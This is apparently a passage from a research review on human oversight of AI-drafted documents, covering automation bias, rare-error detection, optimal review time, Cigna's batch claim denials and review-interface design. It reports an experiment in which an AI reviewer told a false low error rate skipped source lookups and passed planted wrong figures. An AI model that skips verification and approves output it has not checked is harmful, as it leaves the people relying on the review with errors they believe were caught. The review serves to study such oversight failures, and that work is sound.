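*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* compares omissions in AI-drafted and physician-written notes. The researchers audited 50 AI-drafted notes for patients leaving an emergency department and found six omissions and one invented detail. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the patients with omissions, and in 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were minor. It could also mean that physicians and the AI system tend to overlook the same things,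 which would make review a weak safeguard against those omissions.

Five of the six physicians removed the one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and the physician who didn't was the least experienced. Review also seems to work well on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Speech recognition often gets a word wrong, which can make the sentence nonsensical. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence around them, so reviewers probably won't catch them as reliably.

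### When the AI's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors trained in AI. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. One group of 22 got unaltered recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

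The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the group with flawed advice would have got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with about 90% with good advice. That is a large drop, but physicians would still have reached the right diagnosis in most of the flawed cases.

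The trial attributes the difference to automation bias. But its control group received correct AI advice, which may have helped its members do better than they could alone. Some of the 14-point difference could therefore come from the second group lacking that help rather than being misled. Separating the two effects would require a third group with no AI.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoid this problem by having each physician answer first without help. In their non-randomised study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer to each, with its cited sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

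In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so a difficult question could have made them both less sure of their answer and more willing to see support in a source. The result is still worrying for documents such as court filings, where readers usually believe a statement because of its citation.

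A person who reviews a draft is arguably in a worse position than these physicians, because the reviewer sees the draft first and has no earlier answer of their own to defend.

Specialists who read images have sometimes resisted wrong AI advice better. In a randomised crossover trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted an error to the patient's detriment in 12. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had experts estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a 25% threshold. They gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. (They also corrected 29 of their own errors with the AI's help, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.)

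Percentages like that 7% look reassuring partly because they include assessments in which the AI was right and nobody could have been misled. In the dermatology results, physicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%), but that was 35% of the 48 decisions in which this could happen. Someone choosing a control for a regulated document needs the second kind of figure, because it estimates what happens when a reviewer is shown a bad draft. The lung pathologists did well even by that measure, with about 12 harmful adoptions for 120 errors, but they were reading images, where the evidence is already in view.

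### Checking documents for a court

Outside medicine, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people checking court paperwork with and without an AI assistant, across 204 paired results. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other side doesn't respond. Someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements, for example that the creditor sued in time and has the debtor's correct address.

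With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter. The accuracy gain was 6.0% in relative terms, which implies unaided reviewers were right about 88% of the time. The assistant therefore removed nearly half of their errors. For one requirement, the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, it removed 62% of errors. The researchers saw no evidence that the assistant reduced recall, the share of true instances a reviewer identifies.

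The study's results are encouraging for AI as a checker, but they don't measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. The averages combine cases in which the assistant was right with cases in which it was wrong, and the documents came from creditors, whereas a reviewer of an AI draft has to check the system's own work. The study does show that unaided people make a fair number of mistakes in routine document review, so it would be unfair to compare AI with perfect human work.

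### The low-prevalence effect

Catch rates may also depend on how common errors are. When people search images for a rare target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, they miss a larger share of the targets that do appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiments, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30% of targets.

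One explanation is that people become worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Another is that they can tell as well as before but want more evidence before they say so. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer flags and F the share of sound drafts that the reviewer flags by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

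- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the reviewer tells faulty drafts from sound ones;
- the criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging a draft.

A hypothetical reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 flags 84% of faulty drafts and 16% of sound ones. If her criterion rises to 0.75 and her sensitivity stays the same, she flags only 60% of faulty drafts and 4% of sound ones. With no loss of skill, she now misses 40% of faulty drafts instead of 16%.

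The evidence from image search mostly fits this pattern. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, they found a large shift in the criterion (1.80 standard deviations) and no clear change in sensitivity. Professionals did not differ clearly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

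When people rarely find anything, they may also stop looking sooner or stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attributed most of the misses at 10% to wandering attention. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would not help much once their attention has wandered.

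### Does it apply to reading?

The closest test with text is Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), which gave people a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This supports the idea that people are more likely to miss problems in written material when they are rare, but each person in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, and spotting a malicious email is different from comparing a figure with a source.

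Other experiments with text suggest the opposite. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024), 138 students judged whether each of 240 written statements described part of a mental illness. As the share of clear cases shown to one group fell from a third to about 4%, those students became slightly more willing to label statements as mental illness. *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (Harvard Gazette, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged research proposals as an ethics board would. As unethical proposals became rarer, they started to reject innocuous ones.

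Feedback may explain part of the difference. Caruso and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect is stronger when people learn after every item whether they were right, because they keep hearing that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect shrinks, and in some classification tasks reverses. Document reviewers seldom get immediate feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them.

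The kind of judgement probably matters too. A reader's standard for what counts as unethical can drift because it is a matter of degree, whereas a drying temperature either matches the development report or doesn't. As drafts improve, a reviewer might become fussier about tone and wording while missing more wrong numbers, but none of these experiments tested the two together. However, *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found that Danish readers noticed the rarer kinds of grammar error more often. Because these were different kinds of error, rarity may not have been the reason.

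Reviewers probably miss a larger share of clear-cut errors in text when such errors are rare, but the 30% figure comes from image search and isn't a reliable estimate for documents.

### What happens as drafts improve

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, argues that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive, because people are bad at finding rare errors. This is an argument, not an experimental result. It is easy to confuse with the claim that better drafts lead to more escaped errors, which is usually false. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the original image-search figures did apply to 1,000 drafts:

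| | Half of drafts faulty | 1% of drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 500 | 10 |
| Missed by the reviewer | 35 (7%) | 3 (30%) |
| Caught by the reviewer | 465 | 7 |
| Drafts read per error caught | about 2 | about 143 |

Far fewer errors get through, even though the reviewer becomes much less reliable. If drafts contain a tenth as many errors, reviewers can miss more errors than before only if they previously missed less than a tenth of them, because they can't miss more errors than the drafts contain. The physicians in the Biro study missed two-thirds, well above that threshold. The total number of missed errors could still rise if an organisation responds to better drafts by producing many more of them.

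As drafts improve, review finds fewer errors for the same effort. At a 1% error rate, a physician with 50 AI-drafted replies a day would see a faulty one about every other day and spend the rest of the time confirming that the other replies are correct. A manager who sees so few corrections may cut the time for review, even though each remaining error is now more likely to get through.

The rarity of errors probably doesn't explain the poor results in the Biro study. The researchers suggested that seeing mostly sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance, Medical Economics reports. But 4 of the 18 replies (22%) were faulty, whereas targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time in most low-prevalence conditions in the image-search studies. If the low-prevalence effect carries over to such messages, physicians would do even worse with a tool that makes a serious error in one reply out of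 a hundred.

This also complicates testing with seeded errors. If a firm plants an error in every fifth draft and its reviewers catch 80% of them, they may not catch 80% in ordinary work where one draft in 500 is faulty. Planting fewer errors makes the test more realistic but much slower. At one in 500, a reviewer would have to read 10,000 drafts to encounter 20 faulty ones.

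## Does more review time catch more errors?

Reviewers usually catch more errors when they have more time, but they find fewer with each extra minute, and they find far fewer by rereading a draft than by comparing it with its sources. The argument for this is partly mathematical and partly based on evidence from patent examiners, who can have a full working week per document, and from insurance doctors who had about a second.

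### Checking as a search

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search and borrows a formula from a 1946 US Navy report on how to look for things. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula assumes that a reviewer who has not yet found the error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. If κ is 5 minutes:

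| Review time | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 0.4% |
| 1 minute | 18% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 15 minutes | 95% |

The first minute of review adds 18 percentage points and the sixteenth adds less than one. The 5-minute value for κ is only an illustration. A short letter would have a lower κ than a 40-page manufacturing record, so an organisation would have to measure κ for its own documents.

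### The best checking time

The same model gives a best time to stop. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, R the minutes it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs later, with c larger than R. The expected cost of checking for V minutes, counted in minutes, is then

V + q[s(V)·R + (1 − s(V))·c]

One more minute of checking costs a minute. Its benefit is the chance that it turns up an error, multiplied by the c − R minutes saved by catching it, which comes to (q(c − R)/κ)·e^(−V/κ). The reviewer should stop when this benefit has fallen to one minute. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for V gives

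V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

V* is the best checking time. When the error rate q is at or below the threshold q†, checking is not worth the time and V* is zero.

Suppose an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out (c = 600) and a repair takes ten minutes (R = 10). With κ still at 5, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, q/q† is 5.9 and the best checking time is 5 × ln 5.9, or about 8.9 minutes. The total expected time is then about 14 minutes per draft, compared with 30 if nobody checks.

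| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts released with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As drafts improve, a reviewer who follows the rule saves time, but the share of documents that go out with an error (last column) barely changes until checking stops altogether. Reviewers who miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare may therefore be responding sensibly to the costs, not only losing concentration.

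An organisation does not need to know c very precisely. If an escaped error in a master production record led to a loss of 1,000 hours instead of ten, the best checking time would rise from about 9 minutes to 32. It matters more whose losses are included in c. A reviewer who counts only the hour of trouble that an error would cause him (c = 60) would not check at all at a 5% error rate, even if the error could harm patients.

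Making errors easier to find can help more than adding time. If κ rises from 5 minutes to 20, the best checking time in the ten-hour example falls slightly, to 7.8 minutes, and the reviewer catches only 32% of errors. Each minute of checking finds so few errors that it is better to stop early. This is a problem for long documents, and a good reason to put the evidence where the reviewer can reach it quickly.

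The rule is also limited legally because it sometimes recommends no checking, which the FDA's letter to Purolea would not allow, however rare the errors were.

### Where the model fails

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs add no new errors, and that there are no false alarms. The reviewer sets a checking time in advance, based on how common they believe errors to be, and uses all of it even after finding an error.

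If errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the logarithmic rule no longer holds and the share of faulty documents released changes with the quality of the drafts. If the reviewer stops at the first error, that share rises slightly as drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 0.84% when 2% are.

A more serious problem for documents is that, under the formula, a patient reviewer eventually finds every error. Suppose only 40% of errors can be noticed from the draft itself, and the rest can be found only by comparing it with a source or with something the reviewer already knows. The chance of catching an error by rereading is then 0.4 × (1 − e^(−V/κ)), which stays below 40% even after a whole day.

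However search time relates to the chance of finding an error, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate spends no more time checking than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors. In the example with a 5% error rate, a reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% doesn't check at all, which wastes about 16 minutes per draft, counting the time spent dealing with escaped errors. A reviewer who believes the rate is 50% checks for about 20 minutes and wastes only 7.

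### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust, but with AI models as reviewers instead of people. He is an independent researcher working alone, so others need to repeat the experiment.

The drafts were short briefs giving three financial figures for each of three companies. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each missed error as 10 hours lost. On those terms, checking every figure saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

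In the main comparison, 30% of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure that Lijo had planted. No wrong figure got through when he told the reviewer the true rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about 7 fewer lookups per brief on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews.

A warning did little good. In a third version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

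The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where it never opened such a line. In this experiment, misplaced trust led to missed errors before the reviewer had seen any evidence of them. The dermatologists who dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one had seen the sources, so people can also make mistakes after seeing the evidence.

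Another part of the experiment fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer corrected 0% of planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and 100% with nine. The 0% is partly due to the scoring, since a correction counted only if the reviewer restored the true figure, which it could hardly do without the accounts. But someone checking a drying temperature without the development report would have much the same difficulty.

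The results do not fit the search model neatly. The search model predicts a gradual change in the number of lookups, but in 96% of the reviews in which the reviewer knew the true error rate, it looked up either nothing or everything. Nine lookups also found every error, so the search had an end. The reviewer was an AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it may simply have calculated how many lookups to make. People get tired and bored, and they may not believe the error rate they are given, so the 22.5% is not a reliable estimate for human reviewers.

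### Patent examiners with less time

The best evidence on people comes from the US Patent Office, which expects examiners to work faster each time they are promoted to a higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these changes to study review time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at the lowest grade they studied and 23.4 at the highest.

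A patent examiner must grant a patent unless they can set out a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time approves the application. Reviewing a draft is similar in this respect.

Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications. As the examiners' time per application roughly halved, the share they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the controls for experience and other factors. They estimate that if every examiner got as much time per application as the lowest grade, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

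Refusals of inventions as obvious fell the most. To make one, an examiner has to search earlier patents and publications and piece several of them together. Refusals because the invention was useless or of a kind that can't be patented, which an examiner can judge without a search, did not fall. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier work cited in granted patents. With less time, they seem to have kept reading the application but searched less outside it.

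The grant rate may also have risen because supervisors check examiners' work less after the last two promotions, and some examiners became lax. But the rate also rose with earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal level of supervision. It then tended to fall the longer an examiner stayed in a grade, which is not what one would expect if examiners were growing lazier. Informal supervision could still have loosened with each promotion.

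Nobody re-examined the extra grants, so it is also uncertain how many were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman relied on indirect signs of quality. For example, owners were 21 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if it came from a top-grade examiner rather than a bottom-grade one. This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it, because a valid patent may not be worth renewing. In a 2023 paper for The Hamilton Project, a policy group, they later proposed giving examiners more time, particularly at higher pay grades.

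People can also choose to spend less time on a task. Lijo revisits an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They may have trusted the AI too much or thought that a mistake in an experiment mattered little.

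### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case in which doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

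PxDx matched codes and did not write text with a language model, but the doctors were in the position of a reviewer with a queue of ready-made decisions. One of them denied 121,000 claims in the two months. If she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. The search model's 0.4% chance of finding an error in 1.2 seconds is too high here, because it assumes the doctor was looking at something that could reveal an error.

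One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a denial.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and affected only payment, because patients had already received the care. In court, it argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

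One of those lawsuits produced an unusually direct ruling on review time, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Where health plans promised a decision by a medical director, the judge held that Cigna could not satisfy that wording by letting an algorithm decide while a medical director "pushes the button". He also let a claim proceed under a California rule, older than SB 1120, that only a qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. On the facts alleged, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

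At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law. The judge dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs, because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

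The case is still open. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would respond in January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply in March. An earlier schedule set the trial for November 2027.

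Cigna also set time targets for its slower reviews. A follow-up article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes dashboards from early 2022 with a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Some medical directors objected that they could not review these cases well in that time. A target like this in effect caps review time, because doctors who take longer to check another record miss it.

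### Editing takes time too

Reviewers of AI drafts spend some of their time cutting, adding and rewording text rather than looking for errors. This editing can use up the time that the draft was supposed to save.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much clinicians would edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. It compares the drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, and counts the additions and deletions needed to turn each draft into the clinician's reply. It estimates that clinicians would make only 25% to 26% fewer edits with the best systems.

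Even a reply written by one clinician would save another only 24% if used as a draft. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, and a reviewer may spend minutes rewording a draft that had nothing wrong with it.

Adding missing questions mattered more than polishing the wording. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies, but in only 2% of replies from AI systems without special adaptation. In one case, a 32-year-old woman had constant nausea, and the draft said her acid reflux drug might require some change in diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant, which polishing the paragraph about diet would not have prompted.

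*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's own account of the study, says that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. The researchers did not time anyone and leave that to future work. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that a draft may add time if the reviewer has to change 75% of it, and that the benefit becomes substantial only when less than 30% needs changing. His colleagues tell him that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. So editing probably takes longer than writing for some long or poor drafts, but the study doesn't show that this is typical.

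An organisation that sees eight minutes of review time in its log could assume the reviewer spent all eight minutes checking, when they may have spent much of that time rewording.

### Minimum times and workload caps

More review time helps mainly by letting reviewers open the sources. Rereading the draft is useful for finding typing errors, contradictions and sentences that make no sense, but it can't show that a plausible number is wrong. A rule on review time should therefore give reviewers enough time to open the sources, and ideally ensure that they gain nothing by skipping that step.

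A minimum review time keeps the approve button locked for a set period, such as ten minutes. Reviewers can answer email until it unlocks, and the log will then show ten minutes of review, which looks better than two minutes spent actually reviewing. A timer also wastes time on simple drafts and doesn't shorten the queue.

Timers still have some use despite this strong objection. A reviewer who skips the source normally saves several minutes, but a timer removes that saving unless the reviewer has other work to do in the meantime, so at least some reviewers would probably open the file. However, a reviewer with fifty drafts waiting always has other work. It is also easy to set the minimum time too low, and people may come to see a low minimum as official approval for a quick glance.

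A review time of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the file, but even twenty minutes doesn't prove that somebody did. An organisation could leave the approval button unlocked and investigate approvals that came faster than anyone could have opened the sources. Recording which sources the reviewer opened would be better still, although people can open a file without reading it.

A workload cap limits how many drafts one person may review in a day. It is harder than a timer to defeat by waiting, because it removes the queue that gives reviewers a reason to hurry. The patent study supports caps more than timers, since the Patent Office changes how much work it expects and does not lock anyone's screen. A reviewer under a cap can still rush and finish early, so a cap gives people time to check but does not ensure that they do.

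Caps are expensive. The Cigna doctors spent about 100 hours on their 300,000 denials. At five minutes each, the denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an administrative hassle and would mean hiring many more medical directors. An insurer can instead pay small claims that would cost too much to review, which Muney said Cigna had found cheaper before PxDx. A drug company can't skip review of a master production record, so drafts above the cap have to wait.

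The cap has to be based on measurements of reviewers' work. In OpenAI's GDPval study of professional tasks, according to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade a draft of it. At that pace, a reviewer could handle about four drafts in an eight-hour day. An organisation can time its own reviewers as they trace every important statement to its source. It can then plant errors in drafts and compare how many the reviewers catch with different amounts of time. If they catch no more in 40 minutes than in 20, the extra 20 minutes would be better spent on another draft.

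## Which features of the review screen help people find and correct errors?

Reviewers seem to do best when the screen shows the evidence next to each claim and makes them commit to a judgment about the claim. The support for any single feature is fairly limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on overseeing AI consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument, and only a few of the features below have been tested with professionals.

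| Feature | How it should help | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Links from claims to sources | The reviewer reaches the evidence quickly | Law students, as part of a larger assistant |
| Marks on uncertain passages | The reviewer spends time where errors are likely | Professional translators |
| A judgment recorded before the draft appears | The reviewer has a view of their own to compare with the draft | People taking AI advice, but not reviewers of whole documents |
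| Equal effort to approve and reject | Approving is no longer the easy way out | Online workers |
| A required reason | The reviewer has to think before deciding | University students |
| Seeded errors | They keep reviewers alert and measure what they catch | Professionals in experiments; for routine work, only a recommendation |

### Links from claims to sources

In the tablet example, clicking on the drying temperature of 60 °C would open the development report at the line that gives 50 °C. This makes the two figures easy to compare, so reviewers will probably compare them more often.

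The assistant in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* gives a verdict of satisfied or not satisfied for each legal requirement, with a short explanation and quotations that open the court file at the right page. Before writing its answer, the software selects the quotations, looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. This should prevent invented quotations, though a genuine quotation can still fail to support the conclusion.

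The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with a court attorney. Each student then reviewed 12 debt cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged about 55 pages. The researchers randomly assigned some students to use the assistant, and the others had the same files and checklist without it. This gave 204 pairs of reviews, one with the assistant and one without. Three research assistants had independently annotated each case, and the majority view was used as the correct answer.

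| Requirement | Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and suing in time | 78% | 88% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 60% | 7% |
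| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 57% | 30%* |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24%* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.)

Students were 24% to 34% faster on the five requirements where the time saving was significant. Four of those five involve searching many pages for one fact, the kind of task where a link saves the most work.

For the three requirements with significant accuracy gains, the assistant mainly reduced false alarms. The published rates imply that students without it wrongly rejected 93 sound items and missed 12 of 65 defects, while students with it wrongly rejected 41 and missed 10. On the last requirement in the table, missed defects fell from 7 to 1, but wrong rejections rose from 13 to 18, and accuracy barely changed. An organisation that worries mostly about missed defects should therefore look at the two kinds of mistake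 separately.

Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they followed some mistakes that students working without it had avoided. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because students saw them together with the verdict and explanation. However, the earlier research it reviews favours links, because checkable evidence tends to reduce misplaced reliance on AI, while free-form explanations tend to increase it.

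Reviewers can miss errors even with the source in view if they don't understand it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

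*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Checking a document and reviewing a finished draft

The court assistant checked documents it had not written, which may be part of why it worked. It turned each file into a list of questions, such as whether there was a sworn declaration, so a missing declaration showed up as a failed requirement. A finished draft has no such list, so reviewers have to notice omissions themselves.

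The assistant also did not write the creditor's filing, so an error in the filing did not come from the assistant's reading of the evidence. When the same system writes a draft and supplies the links, a misreading can affect both. If the system takes the drying temperature from an outdated report, the link will open that report and the figures will match.

The studies also differ on time savings. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports in 24 cases and rated them about as good as their own. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but did not report significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything. The law students had a narrower task, since they could check a suggested answer against a quotation instead of searching 55 pages for the answer.

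The impressions of three physicians are weak evidence, but an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, described in the default judgment study, points to the same conclusion. Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting, which keeps the reader in the original document, cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries, which give the reader another text to check, improved neither speed nor quality on their own.

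The checklist may also have helped. Both groups of law students had one, while the Los Angeles court has no such standard checklist. Even the unaided students rejected more defective cases than the court had, though the students also had ten minutes per case, compared with about four for the court's attorneys.

### Marks on uncertain passages

Highlighting the passages most likely to be wrong should help reviewers decide where to look. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Six worked without highlights. Each of the others saw one of three kinds of highlight: passages that other professionals had changed, passages that a model trained on known errors had picked out, or passages where the translation model's own word probabilities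 were unstable.

The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as a negated statement or a reversed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. However, they were not consistently faster, and most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

False alarms were a large part of the problem with the highlights. Translators left 63% to 80% of the highlighted text unchanged. These figures slightly overstate the false alarms, because if a translator changed one letter of a highlighted word, the rest of the word still counted as unchanged. Several translators called the highlights distracting.

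Highlights may also draw attention away from errors that aren't highlighted. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without. Translators into Dutch changed about a third less with highlights and concentrated on the highlighted passages. When the highlights came from other professionals, the Dutch group changed about 6% of the unhighlighted text, while colleagues who saw no highlights changed about 11% of the same text. This difference is consistent with highlights causing people to miss errors but doesn't prove it, because some of the extra changes were probably unnecessary and each group had only three translators.

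The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors. People had written those errors into the text, so the translation model was likely to give them a low probability. A model can give a high probability to its own mistakes, and the highlights could miss those.

Omissions are awkward to mark because the missing words aren't in the draft to highlight. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool for medical summaries that flags likely omissions as well as invented statements. Three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews, some with flags and some without. Even with flags, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences. The researchers call these results preliminary.

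Reviewers shouldn't assume that unmarked text is free of errors, whichever software makes the marks. In Litvak's benchmark of planted errors, the best single AI system found 71 out of 100.

### A judgment before the draft

In a first-judgment design, reviewers record their own answers before they see the draft. They would do this only for selected items, because writing the whole document first would defeat the purpose of using AI. For example, a benefits officer could record the applicant's income and whether the applicant qualifies, and a drug reviewer could enter the drying temperature from the development report. The screen would then highlight any mismatch with the draft.

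The evidence that people find more errors when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer is mostly indirect. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people were more critical of AI advice if it came after a delay or only on request. Those designs allowed people to judge first but didn't require it. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues did answer first, and they still gave up more than a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen the AI's answer first, but no group in the study did.

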